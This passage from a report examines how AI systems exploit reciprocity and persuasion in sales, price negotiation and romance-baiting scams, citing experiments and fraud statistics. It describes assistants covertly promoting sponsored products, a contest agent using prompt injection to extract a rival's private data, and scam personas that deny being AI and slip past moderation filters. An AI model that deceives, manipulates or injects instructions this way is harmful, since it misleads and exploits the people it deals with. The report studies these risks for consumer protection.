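There is now good evidence that language models can change what people choose. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue as a reward. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some readers used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, while others talked to one of five leading models.

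| How people chose | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly spotted the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant with sponsored books first and neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide the promotion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

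People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Helpful conversation alone made little difference, since people who used the neutral assistant chose sponsored books about as often as those who searched. This doesn't rule out an effect of gratitude, because the neutral assistant's users couldn't have known which book would benefit the assistant's owner.

The labels provided that information, but they also warned people to be careful. The share who chose a sponsored book fell by less than six points, and the change was not statistically significant. Disclosing the seller's interest also made little difference in Munich. The causes may differ. A reader may ignore a label because the assistant's arguments convinced her, while the Munich decision makers knew they were choosing a worse product.

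Salvi and colleagues sorted the assistants' tactics into 11 types, and none of them was a favour or an appeal to gratitude. Casting doubt on the other books and describing them flatly were most closely linked to success, followed by tailoring the pitch to the reader's tastes. The assistants chose their own tactics, so these links don't prove cause, but they suggest that ordinary persuasion was enough.

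The readers don't seem to have lost much. Salvi and colleagues offered everyone $1 instead of the book, and people the assistant had persuaded kept the book about as often as the rest. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, about five in every 100 persuaded people switched to the dollar, compared with about one in 100 people who had used the search page. Those who switched come closest to the report's idea of exploitation, because they changed their minds once they knew the assistant's purpose. But most people didn't change their choice, and nobody had spent their own money.

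In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 shopping websites to see either the ordinary site or a version where they could also chat with Javo, a sales agent that told them it was an AI. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Tannenbaum works for the company that sells Javo, so he has an interest in a good result. But the finding is in line with an earlier study he cites, in which a chatbot on a large international retail platform raised sales by 16.3%.

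On 20 of the sites, Tannenbaum also compared Javo with human sales staff. About 11% of the people who chatted bought something, whether they chatted with Javo or a person, but a conversation with Javo cost 1.8% as much. This supports the earlier assumption that software makes it cheap to give customers attention.

Javo's training shows how a firm could unintentionally end up with an AI that exploits reciprocity. Its developers paired replies that sellers had given at similar points in real conversations, and trained the model to prefer the reply that came before progress towards a sale over the one that came before the customer stalled or left. If customers buy more after a seller mentions how much time he has spent on them, this method would reward such remarks. Tannenbaum also trained Javo not to invent discounts or product claims, but reminding a customer of past help breaks neither rule.

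None of these experiments separates reciprocity from persuasion. A chatbot that answers questions also informs customers, recommends products and makes buying easier, and any of these could raise sales. Return rates and complaints stayed within the limits Tannenbaum set in advance, but the furniture customer who bought a protection plan out of politeness might never complain.

A shop could isolate the effect of reciprocity by adapting Fogg and Nass's original experiment. One assistant would draw the floor plan for every customer, then offer the protection plan to half of them. A second assistant would offer it to the rest in the same words, with access to the same information. Since both groups would get the same help and the same pitch, higher sales in the first group would suggest that customers were repaying the assistant that had helped them. A tiny fraction of the traffic in Tannenbaum's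 trial would be enough to detect even a small difference.

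## Concessions in price negotiation

A price cut, like a free floor plan, can make a customer feel that she should give something in return. When a seller comes down by $20, many buyers feel that they should come up a little. This is a reciprocal concession, one made because the other side has just made one. A floor plan is of some use to the customer, but a price cut may be worth nothing to her, because the seller chose the starting price. A shop that would gladly sell a lamp for $120 can ask for $180 and then come down by $60.

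### The door-in-the-face experiment

In 1975, the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his team showed that people are more likely to grant a favour if they have just refused a bigger one. Psychologists call asking for the bigger favour first the door-in-the-face technique. *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, recounts that the team asked 72 students at Arizona State University to spend two hours supervising young offenders at the zoo. Students who had first refused to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre every week for two years were more willing to make the zoo trip.

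Cialdini's team attributed the result to reciprocity. A person who replaces a large request with a smaller one seems to have made a concession, so the listener feels that she should make one too, by saying yes.

Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, put the same questions to people at the University of Cologne and got much the same answers. Readers' notes on Hypothesis (2021), a tool for annotating web pages, quote the share who agreed to the zoo trip in both experiments:

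| What people heard first | Arizona | Cologne |
|---|---|---|
| A large request, which they refused | 54.1% | 51.3% |
| Nothing | 33.3% | 37.9% |
| Another small request | 33.3% | 29.6% |

The last row shows that a second request doesn't work simply by wearing people down. In Arizona, with about 24 students in each group, the whole effect came from five people. The German researchers approached 410 people, so their experiment is much better evidence. Genschow and colleagues left out anyone who accepted the large request. If anything, this understates the effect, since someone willing to volunteer for two years would presumably also have agreed to the zoo trip.

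Contrast may explain some of the result, because a two-hour trip looks short next to two years of volunteering. Results from the group that heard two small requests don't rule this out. A seller also gains from contrast, because $140 looks cheap next to $180.

Medical Xpress' *Famous 'door-in-the-face' persuasion strategy results in verbal, but not behavioral compliance* (2012) describes University at Buffalo research which found that the door-in-the-face technique gets people to agree but has no significant effect on whether they follow through. This may protect a person who promises a donation and has a week to think about it, but it is less likely to protect an online buyer, who often pays within seconds of agreeing. The technique can also backfire with people who think less concretely, according to UT Austin News' *Popular ‘Door-in-the-Face’ Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire,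 Study Shows* (2013).

### How software decides when to concede

Programmers wrote software that could haggle long before language models existed. In 1998, Faratin, Sierra and Jennings described two kinds of concession rule that are still useful for understanding such software. One bases concessions on the time left, and the other on what the opponent has just done.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, give the time-based rule as a formula. For a buyer, it is:

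offer = lowest price + (highest price − lowest price) × t^(1/e)

Here t is the share of the available time that has passed, from 0 to 1, and e sets the pace of concessions. Suppose a buyer's software starts at $100 and may go up to $140. Halfway through, it offers $120 if e is 1, $110 if e is 0.5, and about $128 if e is 2. When e is below 1, the formula saves most of the concessions for the second half, although Shah and colleagues describe such values as conceding early. A seller's software can use the same rule in reverse, starting high and coming down.

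A seller that follows a fixed concession schedule lowers its price whatever the buyer does. A buyer who sees the cut as a kindness and raises her offer in return is repaying the seller for something it would have done anyway.

Under the matching rule, the software matches some or all of the other side's last concession. If the buyer raises her offer by $10, the seller might lower the price by $8. This protects the software against an opponent who refuses to move, because the software then doesn't move either.

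People follow neither rule exactly. Shah and colleagues found that human negotiators tend to hold firm for much of a negotiation and make their concessions in a short burst. For simplicity, the next calculation assumes that a buyer matches the seller steadily.

### What a high opening price earns

Suppose a buyer opens at $100 and comes up by 80 cents for every dollar the seller comes down. If the seller opens at $140 and keeps cutting its price until the two meet, they agree on $117.78.

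To see why, call the buyer's opening offer B, the seller's opening price S, the fraction she returns a, and the final price P. By the end, the seller has come down by S − P, so the buyer has come up by a times that amount:

P = B + a(S − P)

Solving for P gives:

P = (aS + B) ÷ (1 + a)

If the seller opens at $180 instead, the final price is $135.56. The seller comes down by $44.44 rather than $22.22, so it looks twice as generous, but it earns $17.78 more. The extra concession costs it nothing because it never expected anyone to pay $180.

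| Fraction the buyer returns | Final price if the seller opens at $140 | Final price if the seller opens at $180 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| 0.5 | $113.33 | $126.67 |
| 0.8 | $117.78 | $135.56 |
| 1 | $120.00 | $140.00 |

The more faithfully a buyer returns concessions, the more she loses to a seller who inflates the opening price. Falk and colleagues found that people judge an offer by the options the giver turned down, which suggests why she might not notice. She compares $135.56 with the $180 the seller could have insisted on, although $180 was never a realistic price.

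A firm could use data to estimate how much its customers concede in return for a concession. In *What can we learn from applying machine learning to bargaining?*, Polanski and Sikora (2025) used data from an online experiment to build a model that predicts what share people will demand. They then built one bargaining algorithm that imitates people and another that responds optimally to the imitator. They tested the algorithms in simulations, but, as with MAX, a shop could use its own records instead.

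A buyer who pays more is not always exploited in this report's sense. If the lamp is worth $150 to her, paying $135.56 still leaves her $14.44 better off than not buying it, and the seller has only taken a larger share of the gain. She is exploited if the lamp is worth $125 to her and she would have refused to pay more than that had she known the opening price was invented. A buyer who is sure the lamp is worth $125 to her will not pay more. The danger is greatest for goods such as a used camera, whose value she may judge partly from the opening price.

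### When a high opening fails

An inflated opening price can drive buyers away before the haggling starts. Suppose the lamp costs the seller $90. The seller makes $27.78 on each sale if it opens at $140 and $45.56 if it opens at $180. If 100 buyers would bargain at $140, opening at $180 earns more only if at least 61 of them stay.

Knowing the market price helps a buyer even more. If she has seen the same lamp elsewhere for $120, she won't go above that. Opening at $180 then earns the seller at most $2.22 more than opening at $140, and it may send the buyer to the other shop. This protection works well for new goods with a model number but poorly for used or custom-made ones.

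A buyer can also stop matching the seller's price cuts. If she responds only to the first $20 of cuts, which takes her to $116, and then refuses to move, the seller has to come down to $116 whether it started at $140 or $180. Or she can open lower. If the seller starts at $180, opening at $68 instead of $100 brings the final price back to $117.78. Experienced hagglers routinely open low, but a buyer who feels rude offering $68 for a $180 lamp may not.

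The formula applies whether the software is buying or selling. If a firm's buying software raised its offer by 80 cents for every dollar the seller conceded, the firm would overpay just as a human buyer would, and a human seller could discover this by raising her opening price.

### Haggling software in use

The best-documented haggling agent is FishBargain, which Alibaba built for people selling second-hand goods on its Chinese marketplace Xianyu. These private sellers are often offline when a buyer writes, and many don't haggle well. *FishBargain* (Kong, Han et al., 2025) reports that thousands of sellers have tested the agent.

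FishBargain handles each message in three steps:

1. **Finding the price.** It works out the buyer's latest offer from the conversation, including offers such as "20% off", and shows its calculation.
2. **Choosing a move.** A language model picks one of seven actions, such as answering a question, making a counteroffer or holding at the seller's lowest price. It also considers what the buyer might do next.
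3. **Writing the reply.** If the move needs a new price, the program draws one at random from a range, taking account of the buyer's latest offer and the seller's lowest price. The language model then writes the message.

The program also chooses one of seven "language skills" at random for each reply. The developers drew these skills from real negotiations. One is to offer extras such as a gift or free shipping, and another is to appeal to the buyer's emotions with humour, complaints or a shared identity. The others include stressing the item's quality, warning that it may sell soon and replying without any tactic.

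Kong and colleagues tested the parts separately and together. They report the seller's share, which is how much of the gap between the lowest acceptable price and the listed price the seller kept.

| Version | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Seller's share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 55.3% | 4.8% |
| With language skills added | 59.6% | 9.6% |
| With the price finder added | 68.2% | 14.9% |
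| Complete system | 69.3% | 15.4% |

For an item listed at $100 with a lowest price of $80, the complete system would sell at about $83.08 on average, compared with $80.97 for the language model alone. (Kong and colleagues say that a higher share favours the buyer, but their formula shows that it favours the seller.)

Most of the improvement came from keeping track of the numbers. The price finder alone raised the deal rate by 12.9 percentage points, while the language skills alone raised it by 4.3. Those skills include market comparisons and plain replies as well as gifts and emotional appeals, so the part of the gain that could depend on reciprocity is probably less than 4.3 points.

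These figures don't come from completed sales. The language model GPT-4o judged whether the two sides had reached a deal and at what price. Kong and colleagues don't say whether the buyers in this test were people, or whether gifts or emotional appeals led anyone to pay more. A gift that comes with a used camera may benefit the buyer.

Some of the same developers have since built a larger test for such agents. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Bargain Skills in LLM-Based Seller Agents* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2025) presents 3,014 bargaining tasks covering 9,892 products, and checks whether an agent can follow what a buyer wants over a long conversation. This skill can help an agent serve a buyer better, for example by remembering that she needs a warranty. The agent could also remember how quickly she made concessions and hold out for a higher price, but the test doesn't measure whether it does.

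Liang and Xu (2026) say in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that Walmart has deployed agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Firms often don't negotiate such contracts because each is worth too little to justify a negotiator's time. According to Human Progress' *Contract negotiation bots could soon be on both sides of the table*, one bot can run 2,000 negotiations at once, day and night, while giving suppliers time to prepare bids and counteroffers. Neither account shows that the software opens with inflated demands or relies on suppliers reciprocating its concessions.

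### How people bargain with software

The clearest evidence from people suggests that an AI negotiator gets better terms by pushing hard than by being accommodating. *Brave new procurement deals* reports three experiments, two with business students and the third with professional negotiators, in which people played a supplier and a chatbot based on ChatGPT played the buyer. A competitive chatbot won larger discounts and better payment terms than a collaborative one and finished sooner, but it earned less trust.

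The collaborative chatbot won smaller discounts, which suggests that people weren't mainly repaying kindness. It might still do better over several years with the same supplier, who could respond to a harsh deal by giving other customers better service. The result is also consistent with people reciprocating concessions, because a competitive negotiator can start with an extreme demand and then retreat from it. An experiment could test this directly by having an AI seller open at $140 with some people and $180 with others, while keeping the same lowest price. For a third group, one assistant could quote $180 and a different one could then offer less, which would keep the contrast between the prices but remove most of the sense that anyone had made a concession.

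People may also see an algorithm's price as better informed than a person's. In *Bargaining with algorithms*, Shen and Jin (2024) ran five studies covering shops, businesses and private sales. People adjusted their counteroffers less when they faced an algorithm, because they believed it made precise decisions and knew the market well.

This could hurt or help a software seller, depending on whether the buyer adjusts too little from her own first offer or from the seller's. If she sticks to her own and returns only half of each concession instead of 80%, a seller that opens at $180 gets $126.67 rather than $135.56. But if she assumes that $180 is about right, she may open at $120 instead of $100. If she still returns 80% of each concession, she will pay $146.67. Shen and Jin's reason fits the second case better, since a buyer who believes the seller knows the market has reason to stay close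 to its price.

Liang and Xu describe *Haggling with a bot* (2026), in which Chen and Huang had people play retailers who bargained with LLM suppliers. The results resembled bargaining between people in many respects, but to behave stably, the models needed outside guidance on the lowest profit to accept.

People also bargain according to ideas of fairness that software may not follow. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player knew what the chips were worth to her but not what most of them were worth to the others, and she was paid any increase in the value of her chips in real money. The researchers then gave the same starting chips to groups of language models and to groups of programs written for the game.

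In the medium-difficulty version, people achieved 59% of the best possible total gain and language models achieved up to 62%. People proposed trades that looked fair, but the other players often rejected them. GPT-4o proposed trades that gave away more, and other copies of it usually accepted. The specialised programs made selfish proposals that were often rejected, yet they gained the most, between 74% and 80% of the maximum across the versions.

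The experiment doesn't show whether a selfish program would beat a fair-minded person, because people played only with people and programs only with programs of the same kind. A program that assumes its opponents will accept any trade that benefits them could do badly against people who reject unfair trades, as responders do in the ultimatum game.

A negotiator can also spread concessions over several deals. Johnathan Mell and Jonathan Gratch have built negotiation agents that trade favours with people. This can benefit both sides. A supplier might deliver early this month at a cost of $50, saving the buyer $200, if the buyer agrees to return a similar favour next month. But, as in the last round of a trust game, a buyer's software that is already set to switch suppliers could request one more early delivery and promise a larger order that it will never place.

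### Warmth without a better price

An AI negotiator gives up even less by using friendly words than by cutting an inflated price. In the largest test of how such words affect negotiations, AI negotiators dealt only with each other. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the test in February 2025 as an online contest in which people wrote the negotiators' instructions, according to Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) report the results of about 180,000 negotiations over such things as the price of a chair, a lease and a job offer in *Advancing AI Negotiations*.

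A language model rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning forcefulness. Warm negotiators earned more overall. They asked more questions and expressed more gratitude, and other agents rated negotiating with them more highly.

Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more. Warm agents still earned more overall because they reached more deals. For example, an agent that gains $20 in 90% of its negotiations averages $18, while one that gains $25 in 60% averages $15.

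This pattern is the opposite of what exploitation would produce, since the warm agents seem to have accepted worse terms in exchange for agreement. Curhan, one of the researchers, adds that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to stay in the negotiation. One of the agents that claimed the most value in the contest used prompt injection, a tactic unrelated to warmth. It inserted instructions meant to make the other AI reveal its private information.

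Whether people would respond in the same way is uncertain. The human and AI ratings of how a negotiation felt were correlated at 0.58, which Vaccaro and colleagues take as a sign that the findings carry over to people. But people who rate a negotiator much as an AI does may not make similar concessions. In a later article, *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) describe the evidence on how people respond to an AI's warmth as mixed. The research they cite on human negotiators is also mixed. In one study, warmth led to worse results in haggling over a price, while in another, deliberate displays of positive emotion helped people close deals and win concessions.

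Vaccaro and Curhan also point out that few people can be very warm and very forceful at once, or keep it up when the other side is hostile. Software can do both, so an AI seller could thank a customer for every message and sympathise with her budget without ever lowering the price. If she raised her offer because the conversation had been pleasant, she would be reciprocating a concession the seller had never made.

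### Models that give way too easily

Until recently, many language models were more likely to be exploited in a negotiation than to exploit anyone. Shah and colleagues had each of four small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 negotiate the sale of a house against a copy of itself. The seller would accept anything above $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000, but neither knew the other's limit.

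People given the same task typically settled at $230,000, which splits the $10,000 gap equally. Two of the models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, typically settled at $225,000, so the seller gained nothing. Sellers often revealed their lowest price early, against instructions. When the researchers gave one side a better alternative or more time, the models tended to concede more when they were in the stronger position and less when they were in the weaker one.

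Giving way easily didn't make the models honest. GPT-o4-mini invented an alternative offer in 7% of its negotiations, compared with 3% for people.

Larger and newer models agree to fewer contracts that lose money. Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, and told both sides not to accept a loss. The weakest group of models still accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases. The middle group did so in 0.6% and the strongest group never did. The strongest models took an average of 3.25 rounds to agree, compared with 2.75 for the weakest.

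A strong model can avoid a loss and still give away most of the gain. Alibaba's best Qwen model kept only 27% of the available profit when it sold to the best models from the other companies, while Google's best model kept 48% as a seller. When each model negotiated with itself, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. A firm could therefore pay for a very capable model that sells poorly. In Anthropic's Project Deal, where AI agents traded employees' belongings, more capable models got better terms, but all the agents came from the same company.

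Instructions can change how an AI agent bargains. Liang and Xu told each model how much value its side would lose with every round of delay. These figures explained 90% of the variation in the profit split that the experiment's design could account for. A firm can tell its agent to act as though it loses nothing by waiting, even if that isn't true, while a customer whose fridge has just broken can't be as patient.

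These negotiations were between machines, so they don't show how much more a patient AI seller could get from a person. They suggest that customers won't be protected for long by how readily small models from 2025 concede. A firm can choose a model that concedes less, rewrite its instructions or, as FishBargain does, have a separate program set the price while the language model writes the messages.

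## Scams that build trust over weeks

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger spends weeks or months becoming the victim's friend or partner, then persuades her to put money into a fake investment. Unlike a customer in a negotiation, she doesn't know that the other side wants her money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud, a category that includes many of these scams, at $7.2 billion for 2025, based on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Criminals already use language models to help write the messages, and in one small experiment people trusted a model posing as a new friend more than they trusted a person doing the same.

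### From friendship to payment

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, along with five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

One scam of this kind has three stages. Workers first contact large numbers of strangers and drop those who seem poor, sceptical or slow to reply. They then message the rest every day, sharing invented life stories and hinting that they have succeeded as investors. Once a victim trusts them, senior staff take over and steer her to a fake investment platform that shows impressive gains. She can often withdraw a small sum at first. When she has put in much more and tries to take it out, the scammers invent fees or freeze her account,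 until she runs out of money or gives up.

The early withdrawal makes a larger payment look safe, as the trained algorithm's early repayments do in the repeated trust game.

In the game, the experimenter triples the money, but in the scam, the scammers themselves must pay any profit the victim withdraws. Suppose she deposits $500, withdraws $600, then deposits $20,000 and loses it. The scammers gave up $100 to earn $20,000, and they would break even on such payouts if only one person in 200 made the large deposit. Weeks of conversation cost them far more than the payouts, which is why they are so selective about whom they befriend and why cheap software could change the business.

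Reciprocity is less obvious in romance-baiting than in scams where the victim sends money to an invented partner for a fake hospital bill. That victim may be repaying affection, but a romance-baiting victim thinks she is investing for her own benefit, on the advice of someone who cares about her.

Reciprocity can still help bring her to that point. One victim told Gressel and colleagues about refusing for a long time to invest. The scammer praised this caution, apologised for any discomfort and then asked the victim to help manage his own account. He seemed to trust the victim with his money first, which may have made it harder for the victim to keep distrusting him.

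### Jobs that pay a little first

Some job scams build trust through early payments rather than friendship. In a task scam, people do simple online work, such as liking videos, while an app shows their commissions growing. The US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2024), reports that many receive small payouts at first, which lead them to trust the system. The app then requires a deposit before they can finish the next set of tasks and collect their earnings. They lose the deposit and never receive the remaining earnings.

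The FTC estimated from a sample of complaints that about 20,000 people reported task scams in the first half of 2024, compared with about 5,000 in all of 2023. Reports of online job scams in general rose another 19% in the first half of 2025, according to *FTC data confirms job offer text scams are 4 times more common* (Merritt, 2025).

These early payments are wages, so the worker has no kindness to repay. She has seen the system pay out, and she doesn't want to lose the balance on her screen. Task scams therefore suggest that small repayments can win people's trust without gratitude or affection, as they may have in the trust game.

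People may risk more when a scammer has befriended them. The average loss in complaints to the FBI was about $117,000 for cryptocurrency investment fraud and about $14,700 for employment fraud. But people looking for casual online work probably have less to lose than people with savings to invest, and both categories include other kinds of scam.

### A week of messages from two strangers

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a language model could befriend targets. They enrolled 32 people, mainly from a university community, in what they described as a study of online relationships. Ten dropped out, leaving 22.

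Each participant exchanged text messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person with six hours of training. The other was a program built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and partly on OpenAI's GPT-4o, both now old models. Participants didn't know that one partner was a program.

Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. The program imitated the way people text, remembered earlier conversations and revived ones that had gone quiet. On the fourth day, it pretended to be ill. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to try a harmless app.

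Participants trusted the program more overall (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in the partner (p = 0.004). The program also scored higher for reliability, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

The program persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people) to try its app, compared with 18% (about four) for the human partner. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but give no p value. An exact test for paired answers gives p = 0.03 if all four people who tried the human's app also tried the program's, and at least 0.07 if any of them didn't.

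The apps also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the program recommended a productivity app that it said it had helped improve. Some participants may have found the productivity app more useful, or felt that trying it would do their new friend a favour.

The human partners were not a strong benchmark either, because they took part as one of their normal work duties, whereas real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their targets. Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers would probably do better. The experiment therefore shows that a model could outperform briefly trained amateurs, but leaves open whether it could outperform a scam centre's staff.

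Trying a free app also carries much less risk than sending someone $20,000. Participants knew they were in a study, and their partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, so the request may have looked like one more task. That makes 46% a poor estimate of how many people would send money, but it doesn't explain the gap between the two partners, since it would have helped both.

After the week ended, the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Some participants had been suspicious during the week, but nearly all of them had decided their partner was human, including one who had asked directly and believed the denial.

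Because participants thought they were talking to a person, the results provide little evidence of how they would treat an AI that identified itself. The results fit the earlier finding that people who can't tell whether a machine is involved treat their partner as they would a person.

### Gratitude, affection or attention

The participants who tried the program's app may have wanted to repay a week of kindness, liked their new friend, or talked to the program so much that its request was harder to overlook.

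Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the program rather than to the human partner. One called it "a very good listener", and another described its company as "almost addictive". A person with other work could hardly be as available, which may explain much of the program's advantage.

Attention can itself be a gift that people feel they should return. It can also create affection, which makes people helpful without any sense of debt, as the Munich gifts may have done. Gressel and colleagues asked participants about trust and connection, but not whether they felt they owed their partner anything, so their study can't separate these explanations.

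A larger experiment could test whether reciprocity makes people more likely to agree to the program's request. The same program could befriend everyone and exchange a similar number of messages with each person, but do only half of them a real favour, such as spending an hour improving a job application. If that half agreed more often, reciprocity would be a plausible reason. The program could also tell some people that the app would help them and others that trying it would help the program's persona. People who merely trusted its judgement should respond better to the first version, while grateful or affectionate people should also respond to the second.

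### How scam groups use AI

Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of staff in one division of a Myanmar scam centre, about 260 of roughly 300 people, contacted victims and worked to win their trust through conversation. Other operations may differ.

From late 2024, the researchers also asked insiders about AI. All 34 interviewed in this period said workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies. Fewer than 35% described experiments with automation, such as one worker using a model to talk to several victims at once.

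No insider reported software that ran the whole friendship stage or the whole scam. Insiders said forced labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. They also said managers gave the final stage to their most skilled staff, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work. Gressel and colleagues expect the friendship stage to become fully automated as models get cheaper and police close more compounds.

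OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to create personas and to write and translate messages. Some of its workers posed as people looking for a date, built trust and then introduced fraudulent investments in cryptocurrency or gold. OpenAI estimates that the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets, but could not verify how much they lost. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a more automated network, which posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia and used a chatbot alongside workers who typed requests into ChatGPT.

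OpenAI sees only the groups it catches using its products. Researchers who study criminals' online forums see a different part of the trade. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) found people on these forums trying to use AI to run more romance frauds at once, often still with ready-made pictures and scripts. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) reports that discussion of AI on the dark-web forum Dread was concentrated on the hacking board rather than the fraud boards. Both findings are consistent with the interviews, since a criminal company that trains its own workers has little need to discuss its methods on a public forum.

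AI seems to give scammers labour and fluent language more than expertise. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, 2026) reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which language models gave only limited useful information for committing fraud. The tests did not involve advanced techniques for getting around the models' safeguards. A scam centre that has a playbook already knows how to commit fraud, but it still needs someone to write hundreds of friendly messages a day in Spanish or Arabic.

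INTERPOL (2026) says that fraud enhanced by AI is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional fraud, but does not explain in its announcement how it reached this figure. Even if the figure is right, AI may not be the cause of the higher profits, because the largest and best-run groups may have been the first to adopt it.

### Reported losses and estimates

People reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime of all kinds in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to the FBI. The FBI also counted complaints that mentioned AI.

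| Type of fraud | Reported losses in 2025 | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Romance and confidence | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |

None of these rows isolates romance-baiting, because a victim may describe it as either investment fraud or romance fraud.

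The AI figures depend on what victims noticed. The FBI says many don't realise how far AI may be involved, and a victim who thinks she spent months talking to a man in Singapore has no reason to mention it. Other complaints mention AI that was used for something other than befriending the victim, such as faking a video of a celebrity promoting an investment. So the table can't show how much money people lost because an AI befriended them.

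The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) puts reported fraud losses for 2025 at $15.9 billion, including $7.9 billion from investment scams. This total can't be added to the FBI's because the FTC's database includes complaints people made to the FBI.

Most victims never complain to anyone, so estimates of the true losses are much higher than reported losses. The FTC estimates that fraud may have cost US consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, when reported losses were just over $12 billion. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) unofficially estimates 2025 losses at $148.2 billion for all online crime and $6.3 billion for fraud involving AI. Both figures are about seven times what victims reported to the FBI, so they seem to allow for victims who didn't complain, but not for those who complained without realising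 that AI was involved.

The United States has no agreed official estimate that covers all scams. The GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, recommended creating one, but the FBI disagreed.

### Recognising the scam

Software that checks messages for harmful content has trouble detecting romance-baiting scams, because most of the messages are harmless on their own. Gressel and colleagues had a language model write 250 week-long conversations that imitated these scams but stopped before any request for money. They then ran each message through three filters that developers use to check chatbots.

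None of the filters correctly identified a scam. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the conversations, but always for the wrong reason. For example, it classified an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. Llama Guard 3, from Meta, flagged 97.6% of conversations about fake tax demands, which are full of threats, but only 2% of the romance-baiting ones, also for the wrong reason. The other two filters look mainly for abusive language and missed the tax scams as well.

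A general-purpose model may do better if someone asks it directly whether a message is a scam. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026), ChatGPT correctly classified about 90% of 1,026 scam samples, including 14 of the 15 labelled as romance scams. Fifteen is a small sample, and a useful detector must also avoid flagging messages from real friends. The victim also has to be suspicious enough to ask. Many people evidently are, since *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) reports OpenAI's estimate that ChatGPT is used to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them.

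Asking the new friend whether it is an AI doesn't work. Gressel and colleagues gave their persona's instructions to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, then asked each model five versions of the question, 20 times each. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the persona was an AI. Developers have since replaced these models, and newer ones may answer more truthfully, but criminals can choose whichever model most readily gives false answers. They will also ignore any legal duty to disclose that they are using an AI.

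### Interrupting the payments

Warning victims individually seems to save them a lot of money. In Operation Level Up, the FBI looks for people who are losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud and contacts them. It notified 3,780 victims in 2025, and 78% of them had not known they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each. One man it contacted was about to cash in $750,000 of his retirement savings.

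The savings are an estimate of what victims would have lost if the FBI had not warned them, made without a comparison group of unwarned victims. Some would have stopped sending money anyway because they ran out or became suspicious. But it seems unlikely that all of them would have stopped soon, since they had already sent money to scammers and most did not know they were being scammed.

Authorities can also try to freeze a payment after the victim has sent it. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to do this in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion. The banks froze $679 million, which was 58% of that money but only about 3% of all losses reported that year. A freeze has to happen quickly, so it is more likely to help a company that spots a forged invoice the next morning than a victim who still believes in her investment months later. Many romance-baiting victims also pay in cryptocurrency, which a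 bank can't freeze once it has left their account.

A bank could step in earlier, by delaying a large payment or warning the customer before it goes through. The FBI's figures don't measure either. A delay gives her time to think, but it also gives the scammer another day to reassure her, and after weeks of friendly messages she may trust the scammer more than a standard warning on her bank's website. The delay would probably help more if the bank used it to tell her something new, for example that other customers had reported the same platform as fraudulent.

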